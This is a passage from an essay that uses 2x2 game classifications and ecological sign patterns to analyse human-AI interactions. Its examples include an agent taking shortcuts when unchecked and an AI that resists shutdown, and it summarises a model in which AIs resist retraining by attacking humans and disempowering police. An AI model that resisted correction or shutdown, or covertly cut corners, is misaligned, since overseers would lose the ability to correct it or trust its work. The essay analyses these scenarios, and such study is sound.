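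None of this fits a game in which both players choose once and at the same time. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* notes that Rapoport and Guyer later applied the two ideas to repeated games, where players can respond to each other's choices. "Force-vulnerable" can therefore describe a user who works with the same agent for weeks.

The ten definitions, as that paper words them, also leave three of the 78 games without a class. Like the Prisoner's Dilemma, each has a single equilibrium that is worse for both players than some other outcome. The Run/Shut Down game from the previous section is one of them. Neither player gets a 4 at its equilibrium, Hostile/Shut Down, so it doesn't fit any of the classes with one satisfied player. It is not strongly stable either, because the AI can force a change. If the AI becomes benign, the human does better to run it, and the AI's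 result rises from 2 to 3. The other two games have the same structure. All three fit the paper's broader category of non-stable games, which allows for two dissatisfied players.

### Classifying Trust/Check

We can now apply the rules to the Trust/Check game in order. Neither player has a dominant action. The user does better to trust if the agent is careful (4 instead of 3), but to check if the agent takes a shortcut (2 instead of 1). The agent does better to take a shortcut if the user trusts (4 instead of 3), but to be careful if the user checks (2 instead of 1).

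The third rule needs a single Pareto-efficient outcome, but there are two. Trust/Careful gives the user a 4 and Trust/Shortcut gives the agent a 4, so neither can be improved for both players. That leaves the maximin rule. The user's worst payoff is 1 from trusting and 2 from checking, so the user checks. The agent's worst payoff is 1 from a shortcut and 2 from careful work, so the agent is careful. The natural outcome is Check/Careful, with 3 for the user and 2 for the agent.

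Rapoport and Guyer usually printed the natural outcome in the top left cell, so a reader has to swap the rows of Trust/Check to compare it with their list.

| Trust or Check, redrawn | AI is Careful | AI takes a Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Human Checks** | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Human Trusts** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |

At Check/Careful, the user can gain by trusting instead. Once the user trusts, the agent can gain by taking a shortcut. The user can then gain by checking, and the agent can then gain by being careful, which returns them to Check/Careful. The game is cyclic because at every outcome one of the players can gain by switching, so there is no equilibrium in which each player settles on one action.

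We learn little about such a game from its natural outcome. That outcome is not an equilibrium, and it is worse for both players than Trust/Careful, which gives the user 4 and the agent 3. Both would welcome a deal in which the agent works carefully and the user does not check, but the agent could then gain by breaking it. The game does have an equilibrium in which both players randomise, so the user checks only some of the time. How often the user checks depends on the sizes of the payoffs, which the ranks do not show.

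The class also depends on what the AI's payoffs represent. The ranks above describe a training score, but the previous section gave two other sets of ranks for the same agent, and they lead to different classes.

If the ranks describe the model's choices, taking a shortcut is the agent's dominant strategy and the user's best reply is to check. The natural outcome is Check/Shortcut, which gives the user a 2 and the agent a 3. Neither player is satisfied, but neither can profit from a threat or a forced move, so the game is strongly stable. If the ranks describe the developer's interest instead, careful work is the dominant strategy, both players get a 4, and the game is absolutely stable.

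### Neighbouring games and later schemes

Rapoport and Guyer's classes do not show how close two games are to each other. Later authors measured closeness with the payoff swap, which exchanges two adjacent ranks for one player. Each player has three possible swaps (1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4), so a strict game has six neighbours. *Game theory analysis when playing the wrong game* (2023), which also prints all 78 games, groups a player's table with the three that that player's swaps produce.

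Trust/Check and Run/Shut Down are neighbours, because swapping the AI's two lowest ranks turns one into the other. That swap changes a game with no equilibrium into one whose only equilibrium is bad for both players. The Prisoner's Dilemma is two swaps from Stag Hunt, because both players must swap their top two ranks.

Goforth and Robinson (2005) used swaps to arrange the games in their periodic table. They counted mirror-image games separately, so the table has 144 cells, with the 12 symmetric games on a diagonal and the two games in each mirror-image pair on opposite sides of it. An analyst can therefore record whether the human or the AI holds a given position. *Navigating the Topology of 2x2 Games* (2010) points out that the arrangement also groups games with similar numbers of dominant actions and equilibria and similar degrees of common interest. These similarities are structural,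 and the table does not depend on predicting what the players will do.

Before Bruns (2015) proposed a naming scheme for all the ordinal games, only a few of them, mostly symmetric ones, had established names. The scheme builds the name of an asymmetric game from the two symmetric games that supply its rankings. For Trust/Check these are familiar. The user's ranks are those of a player in Stag Hunt, with trusting in the place of hunting stag. The agent's ranks are those of a driver in Chicken, with careful work in the place of swerving. A name that combines Stag Hunt and Chicken preserves each side's own problem, which the label "cyclic" hides. The user would like to trust but fears being let down, while the agent wants to get away with as much as it can without a collision. Run/Shut Down combines Stag Hunt with the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the swap changes only the AI's side. (Bruns also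 groups games into families by the payoffs at their equilibria, as *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) describes.)

Bárány and colleagues look only at which ranks occur together, not at the position of the outcomes in the table. They use the number of Pareto-efficient outcomes as a simple measure of how competitive a game is. There are 24 ways to pair one player's four ranks with the other's. Six of these have one efficient outcome, 11 have two, and six have three. In the remaining one, all four outcomes are efficient, so whatever helps one player hurts the other. Trust/Check has two efficient outcomes, so it is only moderately competitive by this measure.

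The measure leaves out what the players can do. Exchanging the 3, 3 and 2, 2 cells of the Prisoner's Dilemma produces Deadlock, where defection is still the dominant action for both players but now gets them 3 each. The two games contain the same four pairs of ranks, so they have the same degree of competition, but self-interest leads to a bad result in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a fairly good one in Deadlock.

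### Games with ties

The counts so far exclude ties, where a player regards two or more outcomes as equally good. Allowing ties gives 75 ways to order four outcomes instead of 24, and so 75 × 75 = 5,625 tables. Counting different layouts and mirror images of the same game only once leaves 726 games. Of these, 78 are the strict games, and the other 648, or 89 per cent, contain at least one tie.

A tie can be thought of as half a swap. If a player's two lowest outcomes become equally good, the game lies between two strict games, one for each way of breaking the tie. *Navigating the Topology of 2x2 Games* uses this idea to place games with ties among the strict ones.

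Fraser and Kilgour catalogued the full set in 1986 and published a taxonomy of it in 1988. According to *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives*, they wanted to classify games by inherent properties and stay neutral between theories of strategic choice. People who disagree about how players reason can therefore use the same scheme. But it has no equivalent of the natural outcome, so it is less helpful for working out where an interaction is likely to end up.

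*Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives*, an October 2025 paper by psychologists in Haifa, takes the opposite approach. It keeps the natural outcome and changes Rapoport and Guyer's rules to handle ties. An action counts as dominant if it is better against one of the other player's actions and equally good against the other. If both of a player's actions have the same worst result, that player has no maximin action. The other player then follows the maximin rule, and the player without a maximin action makes the best reply. If neither player has a maximin action, both choose the action with the best possible result, on the reasoning that caution no longer favours either choice.

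Games that still have no natural outcome after all these steps form an eleventh class. The revision also groups the eleven classes into five categories. Of all 726 games, 236 are absolutely stable, 98 are stable or strongly stable, two resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma, 329 are non-stable and 61 have no natural outcome. The last two categories, in which the payoff ranks do not lead to a stable prediction, make up 54 per cent of the games.

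Ties are likely to matter for AI, because an agent may not care about a difference that matters greatly to a person. DeCanio's AI, for example, cares only about its own survival. If the human ranks the outcomes as in the Run/Shut Down table, Benign/Run is the human's favourite outcome, and no outcome is better for the AI. Even so, the Haifa revision puts the game among the 61 without a natural outcome, because the AI's payoffs give it no reason to choose one action over the other.

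## Reading off who gains and who loses

A game's class does not determine who benefits from playing it. Biologists record who benefits from an interaction with a sign pattern, which gives each party a plus if it gains, a minus if it loses and a zero if it does neither. Mutualism is +/+, as when soil bacteria supply a bean plant with nitrogen and receive carbon in return. In commensalism (+/0) one party gains and the other is unaffected, in parasitism (+/-) one gains and the other loses, and in competition (-/-) both lose. Below, the human's sign comes first, so -/+ means the human loses and the AI gains. We can't assign such a pattern to every one of the 78 games.

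### Where the signs come from

Ecologists took a long time to agree on this vocabulary. In *The Ecology of Mutualism*, Boucher, James and Keeler noted that the term "mutualism" was still disputed, and listed symbiosis, commensalism and cooperation among the competing terms.

Edward Haskell made an early attempt at a complete system, looking for a pattern that would hold across all fields of knowledge. Laetus in Praesens' *An Approach to Systematic Classification of Interpersonal Relationships* traces his diagram of "co-actions" to a 1948 issue of *Science*. Each of two parties can gain, lose or stay as it was, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 co-actions. One party does the work and the other controls it. In Haskell's scheme, a gain for the worker and a loss for the controller is parasitism, and the reverse is predation. An agent that gains while its supervisor loses would be a parasite, and in the reverse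 case the supervisor would be a predator. Ecologists today usually ignore these roles and count each mirror-image pair as one type, which leaves six types.

Laetus in Praesens' *Periodic coaction coordinate system* (1984) reproduces an account of the scheme by Cassidy, who asks how to decide whether an effect is positive, negative or zero. Cassidy answers that "you must have a reference", which can be the state before the interaction began or another point the analyst picks.

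Ecologists measure gains and losses from different baselines. *MIMEco* (2026), a method for modelling the metabolism of pairs of microbes, calculates how well each organism can do alone and sets that result to 1. An organism that scores above 1 when paired gains from the other. *Metabolic modeling of the International Space Station microbiome reveals key microbial interactions* (2022) also compares growth with a partner to growth alone, but counts only changes of at least 10 per cent, so a microbe that grows 8 per cent more slowly with a partner gets a zero. *Strong inter-population cooperation leads to partner intermixing in microbial communities* (2013) looks for effects beyond the ordinary competition for space and food. That competition harms both partners once resources run short, so a microbe with a neutral sign may still be worse off than it would be alone.

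The sign can also change while the zero stays fixed. In *From friend to foe and back* (2025), the bacteria on a plant's roots always benefit, but the plant benefits only if they fix enough nitrogen. *Context Dependency in Bark Beetle-Fungus Mutualisms Revisited* (2021) describes a common view that mutualism, commensalism and antagonism lie on a continuum, and that a pair of species can move along it as conditions change. A sign pattern therefore describes a particular pair in particular conditions, so calling AI agents in general mutualists is as uninformative as calling all bacteria mutualists.

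### Is ChatGPT a parasite?

In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) describe a user who asks a chatbot instead of investigating the world directly. As the user gets out of practice, investigating takes more effort, so the user asks the chatbot more often. Meanwhile, the chatbot learns about the user and, through the user, about the world. Hu-Bolz and Stovold call this characteristic of parasitism because the machine gains information while the human loses an ability.

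Their model is a stochastic game, in which the situation changes from round to round with probabilities that depend on what the players do. The three players are a user, an AI system and the user's environment. Each is in one of two states at a time: the user knows the task well or badly, the AI is strong or weak, and the environment is complex or simple. The simulated user learns by trial and error which kind of prompt works best. The researchers set weights by hand to determine how strongly each player's next state depends on its own current state and on the others.

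In the run they call parasitic, they gave the machine almost no influence on the user and made the machine's next state depend mainly on its current one. They then measured transfer entropy, or how much one player's past helps predict the other's next state. On average over 50 repetitions, the user strongly influenced the machine but learned hardly anything from it.

The second half of this result follows from the weights. More importantly, a one-way flow of information need not harm anyone. A user who teaches a chatbot something and learns nothing in return may have lost nothing, which would make the relationship commensal. In the opening story, the user who is harmed relies heavily on the machine and loses a skill, whereas the machine barely affects the user in the "parasitic" run.

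Hu-Bolz and Stovold acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the model with real data, and they plan to do so through user studies. To justify the word "parasite", those studies would also have to compare users' abilities with what those abilities would have been without the chatbot.

### Four places to put the zero

Rapoport and Guyer's ranks have no zero point to separate gains from losses. An outcome ranked 2 is better for a player than one outcome and worse than two others, but the player could still be better or worse off than if they hadn't taken part. The analyst therefore has to choose a baseline before giving a game a sign pattern, which records who gains and who loses.

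Gains and losses can be measured against at least four reasonable baselines: how each side would have fared with no interaction, the security level, joint cooperation, and each player's worst outcome. The last three can be found from the payoff table, but the first can't, because having no interaction is a fifth outcome and the table contains only four.

Whether an outcome is neutral, competitive or mutualistic depends on the baseline. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint defection gives each player a 2. Defecting guarantees at least a 2, so against the security levels the pattern is 0/0, which is neutral. Joint cooperation would have given each player a 3, so against that baseline the pattern is -/-, which is competitive. Each player's worst rank is 1, so against the worst outcome the pattern is +/+, which is mutualistic.

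The next table does the same for the game in which a user trusts or checks an agent's repair. The security level is 2 for both players, and Trust/Careful takes the place of joint cooperation.

| Outcome | Ranks | Against security levels (2, 2) | Against Trust/Careful (4, 3) | Against worst ranks (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust/Careful** | 4, 3 | +/+ | 0/0 | +/+ |
| **Trust/Shortcut** | 1, 4 | -/+ | -/+ | 0/+ |
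| **Check/Careful** | 3, 2 | +/0 | -/- | +/+ |
| **Check/Shortcut** | 2, 1 | 0/- | -/- | +/0 |

The natural outcome, Check/Careful, is commensal under the first baseline, because the user gains and the agent is unaffected. Under the second baseline it harms both, and under the third it is mutualistic, because both gain. When the agent gets away with a shortcut, the outcome is parasitic under the first two baselines, because the agent gains at the user's expense. Under the third it is commensal, because the agent gains and the user is unaffected.

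Each of these baselines makes some signs hard or impossible to obtain. Nobody can do worse than their own worst outcome, so the last column cannot contain a minus. (Rapoport and Guyer's term "satisfied" has the opposite bias, since it compares a player's result with that player's favourite outcome, which nothing can exceed.)

Security levels have a less obvious bias. An analyst who measures from them will never find a loser at the natural outcome of any of the 78 games. If that outcome is an equilibrium, each player is making the best reply to the other's action. The best reply pays at least as much as the maximin action would, and the maximin action pays at least the security level. If the outcome is not an equilibrium, both players have chosen their maximin actions, so again neither gets less than the security level. The absence of losers therefore follows from the baseline and is not a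 finding about the games.

Joint cooperation is a demanding baseline, since two players can fall short of it and still be better off than if they had never interacted. It is also hard to identify in many asymmetric games. For example, when a user decides whether to supervise an agent and the agent decides whether to ask for permission, no pair of actions is clearly the cooperative one.

No interaction is the baseline closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether AI benefits them. To use it, the analyst also needs to know where working without the agent ranks among the four outcomes; a rank is enough. Suppose the user could fix the bug alone. For a beginner, this might be worse than checking a sound repair (3) but better than redoing a bad one (2), so Check/Careful would be a gain. An expert who can fix the bug in two minutes might prefer that to checking anyone's work, so Check/Careful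 would be a loss. Both users have the same table, so their games belong to the same class.

Whether a person gains or loses from using an agent can depend on whether the comparison is with their situation before they adopted the agent or with what their situation would be now without it. For example, a programmer who adopted an agent last year may earn less than before because everyone else adopted one too, but might earn even less now without it.

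The baseline is harder to define for the AI, because an agent has no score on a task nobody gives it, and without people the agent would not exist. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, deals with this by asking how much an existing AI could produce with all the resources and no human contribution.

Mohseni's model also shows why the choice of baseline matters for safety. Humans and an AI bargain over one unit of resources. If humans get a share x, their payoff is

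u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx),

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything and s is 1, so their payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. This is the no-interaction baseline. Mohseni distinguishes it from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. Disagreement can leave humans worse off than before AI, through open conflict or because the AI outbids them for land and energy.

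Suppose, for illustration, that AI doubles s to 2 and that humans would lose half their earlier payoff if bargaining failed, leaving them with about 0.32. An offer of 35 per cent of the resources gives them about 0.50, so they do better to accept. Suppose also that the AI would be only a fifth as productive without human help, and that a 35 per cent share is enough to keep that help coming. The AI then keeps 65 per cent of the resources at full productivity and produces more than three times what it could alone. Both sides accept the deal because it is +/+ compared with disagreement, but it is -/+ compared with never having met, since humans were better off before.

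Mohseni counts a relationship as mutualistic only if both sides do better than they would with no interaction. Mohseni uses this pre-AI baseline to test the hope that humans will be better off for having AI around, and does not claim that it is the right standard for every purpose.

### Bruns's payoff families

Bruns's payoff families are the closest existing scheme to a classification by benefit. They group games by each player's payoff rank at a Nash equilibrium. *Transmuting Social Dilemmas into Win-win Games* (Bruns, 2010) introduced several of the families, and *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) describes the full set. The counts below are out of 144 because mirror images count as separate games.

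| Family | Ranks at equilibrium | Games | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Win-win** | 4, 4 | 36 | Trust/Check, if the AI's ranks are the developer's interest |
| **Biased** | 4, 3 | 36 | Read or Ignore, where the agent gets the 4 |
| **Unfair** | 4, 2 | 18 | Supervise or Delegate, where the user gets the 4 |
| **Second-best** | 3, 3 | 12 | Deadlock |
| **Sad** | 3, 2 | 8 | Trust/Check, if the AI's ranks are the model's own choices |
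| **Prisoner's Dilemma type** | 2, 2 or 3, 2, with another outcome better for both | 7 | Run or Shut Down |
| **Cyclic** | No equilibrium | 18 | Trust/Check, if the AI's ranks are a training score |

The remaining nine games, including Chicken, have two equilibria, each of which is the favourite of a different player. (Bruns mentions four asymmetric relatives of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but six games besides the Prisoner's Dilemma itself fit the description in the table.)

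Rapoport and Guyer's classes distinguish Read or Ignore from Supervise or Delegate by whether the dissatisfied player can threaten or force a change. Bruns's families show who benefits more in each game. The agent comes closer to its favourite outcome in Read or Ignore, and the user does in Supervise or Delegate.

A dominant action does not guarantee a good result. In the game Bruns calls Called Bluff, one player has the payoff ranks of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the other has those of Chicken. The first player has a dominant action and gets 4, while the other gets 2. In Supervise or Delegate, the agent has the dominant action but gets 2, while the user gets 4.

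Called Bluff is one swap away from the Prisoner's Dilemma, so Bruns warns that a reform changing only one player's ranks can turn a game that is bad for both into one that is excellent for the other player, who then has no reason to support further reform. Retraining an AI agent is such a reform because it leaves the human's ranks unchanged.

The names of the families can mislead, however. "Win-win" means that both players get the outcome they rank highest of the four, which may still be worse than no interaction. Suppose an agent has deleted a user's files by mistake. The user can help with the recovery or leave it to the agent, and the agent can search thoroughly or quickly. If both most prefer a thorough search with the user's help, the recovery is a win-win game. But a user who gets most of the files back has still lost the rest, as well as the time spent helping.

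The label "unfair" treats a gap between two players' ranks as a gap in benefit, but an agent's second-worst outcome may be almost as good for it as its best. Two players who both get a 3, in a game that Bruns would call second-best, may also have gained very different amounts.

The families also show who gains and who loses only if the players reach the equilibrium in question, and in Stag Hunt and similar games they may not. According to *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, Bruns's scheme does not distinguish among the win-win games. For cyclic games, including the main version of Trust/Check, the family does not show who benefits.

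Bruns points out that a quarter of the games are win-win, and that cooperation may therefore be more common than the fame of the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests. This conclusion would follow if payoffs occurred at random, but Bruns accepts that how often each game occurs in practice is an empirical question. The assumption of random payoffs is especially doubtful for AI, because developers choose what they train their agents to do.

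### What +/+ leaves out

Even when both sides gain compared with no interaction, the gains can be very unequal. In the illustrative version of Mohseni's model, humans need half the resources to be as well off as before AI. If the AI would be a fifth as productive on its own, it gains whenever it keeps more than a fifth of the resources. Any human share between 50 and 80 per cent is therefore +/+. At 51 per cent, the human payoff rises only from 0.632 to 0.639, while the AI's output more than doubles. At 79 per cent, the human payoff reaches 0.79 and the AI gains almost nothing.

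Where the deal falls in this range depends on bargaining power. Mohseni finds that as the AI's bargaining power grows, humans end up with no more than their disagreement payoff or what it takes to keep them working, whichever is higher. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes mutualism as the goal for humans and AI, on conditions that include a fair distribution of the gains. A sign pattern cannot show whether the gains are distributed fairly.

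We can't subtract one side's gain from the other's to find out which gained more, because the size of the AI's gain depends on the unit we choose for its output. At a 51 per cent share, the human gains 0.007 and the AI gains 0.29 if we set its full output to 1, but the AI's gain would be 0.00029 if we measured its output in thousands. The same problem affects the measure of alignment in Mohseni's model, which is the weight that the AI gives to the human payoff relative to its own goal. Mohseni notes that a figure such as 0.9 is meaningful only once someone has fixed the units of both payoffs.

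Comparing the two sides therefore requires something that both receive, such as money, time or computing power. We can say that one side received 51 per cent of the resources and the other 49, but we can't infer from this whether they benefited equally. That question may have no answer if the AI has no welfare. In that case only the human can benefit, and it may be more useful to compare the user with the company that sells the agent.

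Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that this comparison often favours the company. Junk food and social media apps show how a producer can adapt a product to people's weaknesses until the producer gains and the customer loses from an exchange that should benefit both. Hila expects the same of AI, partly because a company can design a chatbot to make its users emotionally dependent. A table with only the user and the chatbot as players would not show the company's gain.

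The table can also leave out other people. If a shop owner and an agent work together to write fake reviews, both may get their favourite outcome at the expense of the shop's customers. Small harms can also add up. Hila describes people who each find it sensible to rely on AI answers without verifying them. If everyone does this, shared standards of evidence decline. Each user-AI pair can still be +/+ compared with that user alone giving up AI, even though the whole population is worse off than if everyone had kept checking. Hila's argument is theoretical and does not measure how far any such decline has gone, but it describes a loss that no study of single pairs could detect.

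A plus for "the human" can also hide people who lose. In one of Mohseni's results, several identical groups compete to supply something the AI needs. They undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI depends on the supply. A small group that controls the whole supply can do much better. In a calculated example, a small group that owns the chips stays above its pre-AI baseline until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI does not care about humans at all. The rest of the population needs a well-aligned AI much earlier to stay above its own baseline.

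Third parties can even change whether one member of a pair gains or loses from the other. *Resetting our expectations for parasites and their effects on species interactions* (2022) pools earlier studies of hosts that also face predators or competitors. The parasites' effects on these hosts varied widely, and the paper suggests that in many cases the parasites may not fit the textbook definition, which requires harm to the host. Similarly, an AI agent that costs a small firm more than it saves might still be worth having if the firm's rivals would otherwise take its customers.

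### Signs as a first sort

Unlike finer measures, the sign of an outcome, meaning whether it is better or worse for a player than a baseline, depends only on that player's order of preference. Stretching the payoff scale changes the size of a gain but not its sign, and shifting the scale's zero changes neither, as long as the baseline moves with it. An analyst who distrusts the numbers, or has none, can therefore still establish a sign. Since each sign concerns one player, the analyst also doesn't have to compare a person's welfare with an agent's score.

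Signs are also easy to obtain. Once a user has ranked the four outcomes, asking where doing without the agent would fall in that ranking gives the sign for all four. An organisation with two hundred agents could ask every user this question and look first at the cases where the sign is minus. If users usually reach an outcome that is worse for them than having no agent, the organisation has a reason to withdraw or change the agent, whichever of the 78 games they are in.

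This sort works best for finding losses. A minus for the user means that the user is worse off than with no interaction, even if the size of the loss is unknown. A plus is weaker evidence that all is well, because the gain may be tiny and people outside the table may be harmed. The sort also needs a cutoff for small effects, like the 10 per cent in the study of microbes on the space station, because otherwise an agent that saves its user three seconds a week would count as a mutualist.

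## How strong the temptation is in a Prisoner's Dilemma

In every Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates gains by defecting, but neither signs nor ranks show whether that gain is trivial or enormous. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) models conflict between humans and AI as a Prisoner's Dilemma with numerical payoffs, and some of its conclusions depend on those numbers.

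### Attack or Ignore

In the model, as in law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. Suppose an AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent. The company then does better by shutting down or retraining the first AI. That would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. If it does, the police and the government will probably help the company, which gives the AI a reason to disempower them too.

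Humans and AIs are the two players, and each can Attack or Ignore the other. An attack is anything that keeps the other player from pursuing its goals, so retraining an AI counts as a human attack. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker aims for permanent victory, because an opponent that recovers could strike back. A player that ignores the other pursues its own goals. In each pair of payoffs below, the human's comes first.

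| Attack or Ignore | AIs Ignore | AIs Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans Ignore** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans Attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Here T=5,000, R=3,000, P=1,000 and S=0. Attack is dominant for each side, because it brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side ignores that side, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Each side therefore ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have got from peace.

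These payoffs rest on four assumptions. A successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used. Attacks also have downsides, such as the weapons they use up, collateral damage and the risk of a counterattack. Attacking is better than having to defend against an attack. A war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack.

Attacking has an advantage over defending, so P exceeds S. But T exceeds R only if an attacker seizes more than it loses by attacking, and the four assumptions do not guarantee that. If it loses more, peace is each side's best outcome and the game is a Stag Hunt. If mutual attack is worse than defeat, the game is Chicken. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge both alternatives. They chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape. That makes it a good test of a remedy, but it does not show that conflict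 is the likely default.

The model covers only AIs of moderate power. Humans can reliably control a weaker AI whatever its goals, and a much stronger one could defeat humans at little risk to itself.

### Rights as a way out

Threatening to punish AIs would not help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein therefore ask whether giving AIs rights could change that.

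They begin with basic negative rights, such as a right not to be deleted or given new goals. An AI's owner could still make it work almost entirely for human purposes. Under these rights, humans choose between exploiting AIs and ignoring them, while AIs choose between obeying and attacking.

| Basic negative rights | AIs Obey | AIs Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans Ignore** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
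| **Humans Exploit** | 3,500, 1,500 | 1,000, 1,000 |

The only equilibrium is Exploit/Obey, which is better for both sides than war. But humans are safe only as long as they exploit the AIs. If humans took the kinder option of ignoring the AIs, the AIs would do better to attack.

This peace also depends on the size of T. In the original game, an AI that does not fight back gets 0 and its attacker gets 5,000. The rights effectively transfer 1,500 from humans to AIs. The transfer has to exceed 1,000, or AIs would rather fight than obey. It also has to leave humans with more than 3,000, or they would rather ignore the AIs than exploit them. Any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions.

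Salib and Goldstein then reduce T to 3,999. The ranks are the same, so the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but no transfer works because humans can now give up less than 999 while AIs still need more than 1,000. In general, a suitable transfer exists only if T + S is greater than R + P. A weaker temptation makes this remedy fail because what humans give up for the AIs' rights comes out of what they gain by exploiting the AIs.

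Even when a suitable transfer exists, AIs may not trust it, because every unit the rights give them comes from humans, who would gain by taking it back. Humans who expect AIs to grow stronger also have a reason to strike while humans can still win.

Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. Their example is a sale in which the buyer may refuse to pay and the seller may refuse to deliver. Without enforceable contracts, the payoffs are T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, another Prisoner's Dilemma. With enforceable contracts, a party that breaks the deal has to pay damages and legal costs. If only one party cheats, it gets 2 instead of 5, and the other gets 2 instead of 0. Keeping the deal is now the dominant strategy, since it brings 3 rather than 2 if the other party keeps it, and 2 rather than 1 if the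 other party cheats.

A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce a contract in which an AI develops a vaccine in return for computing power. If each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, 1,667 deals give each side 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Peace is then each side's best outcome, which turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, so each side still needs some confidence in the other.

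The figure of 1,667 depends on the assumption that an attacker's total is 5,000 whenever the attack comes, so an AI that has already earned 4,000 from trade would gain only 1,000 by attacking. If attackers instead keep what they have already earned, only the prospect of future trade gives them a reason not to attack.

The calculation also ignores discounting for the possibility that later gains may count for less or never arrive. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting would generally just increase the number of deals needed, but it can also mean that no number is enough. Suppose that after each deal there is a probability δ of another. Trade from now on is then worth 3/(1 − δ) on average, which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, trade is worth 3,000, and an attack is worth more. Larger deals make peace much easier to sustain. If each is worth 300, δ only has to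 exceed 0.94. Whether the remedy works therefore depends on how the gains from trade compare with those from an attack.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that humans may soon have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply with the idea of comparative advantage, which they illustrate with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers and keep its chips for more valuable work.

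This works only if humans do not use up the resource the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and leave humans without it. Their reply identifies a condition under which trade could last, but does not show that the condition will hold.

Another objection is that an AI could use its earnings to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein answer that moderately powerful AIs would attack anyway if they had no rights, so rights can at worst postpone the conflict. They concede that a later war could be worse if the AI had become unbeatable by then. To prevent this, they suggest forbidding AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons. Once AIs own property, fines can help enforce such rules. They also advise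 against giving AIs a right to copy themselves or a general right to privacy.

The claim that rights can only postpone a conflict depends on the game being a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the game were a Stag Hunt from the start, the two sides could be at peace without any new rights, and making AIs richer could put that peace at risk.

Salib and Goldstein also address the objection that the two sides might cooperate without legal change if trade is valuable enough, and that a law may not restrain them if it is not. They respond that judges, police and companies follow the law, which currently requires them to treat AIs as property. Granting AIs rights would also signal that humans intend to cooperate, which matters because mutual attack remains an equilibrium even with trade.

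That signal is strongest if humans grant rights early, but early rights might be hard to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein think that humans would unite to override those rights if an AI did something terrible. That prospect weakens the remedy, because an AI that expects to lose its rights in an emergency has less reason to rely on them.

The evidence that trade reduces violence comes from studies of people. In one randomised experiment that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Such results make the mechanism plausible, but the voters were not choosing whether to destroy their trading partners.

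### When the players will meet again

Many Prisoner's Dilemmas are less final than Attack or Ignore. A buyer who is cheated once can refuse to trust the seller again, and this threat can make cooperation worthwhile for the seller even without a court.

Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another. Both players cooperate until one defects, after which both defect for good. A player who keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) on average. A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

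R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of this fraction is the one-off gain from defecting. The bottom is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round.

With the payoffs from Attack or Ignore, the required probability of meeting again is 2,000/4,000, or 0.5. The game would still be labeled a Prisoner's Dilemma if T were 3,100 or 50,000, but the required probability would be very different. With T at 3,100 it would be 100/2,100, or about 0.05, and with T at 50,000 it would be 47,000/49,000, or about 0.96.

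The condition does not apply to Attack or Ignore, because a successful attack ends the relationship. It does apply to the buyer and seller without a contract. Their payoffs are the same numbers divided by 1,000, so they too need a probability of at least 0.5. Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because both players always defecting is also an equilibrium.

When T is 50,000, the players do better by taking turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates, than by both cooperating every round. Each then averages 25,000 a round instead of 3,000. Alternating gives a higher average whenever 2R is less than T + S, which is why many researchers exclude such games from their definition of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Taking turns is also much easier to sustain than steady cooperation. A player whose turn it is to get nothing will accept it if the chance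 of another round, which would bring 50,000, is at least about 0.02.

Rapoport proposed a simpler measure of how strongly the payoffs favour cooperation, the cooperation index:

(R − P)/(T − S).

The index divides the benefit of mutual cooperation by the gap between the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited. In a Prisoner's Dilemma it lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value should go with more cooperation. Unlike the repeated-play condition, it takes account of S, the payoff for being exploited. If S fell from 0 to −5,000 in Attack or Ignore, the index would drop from 0.4 to 0.2, but the required probability of another round would still be 0.5. A player who worries about being exploited might well care about the lower S.

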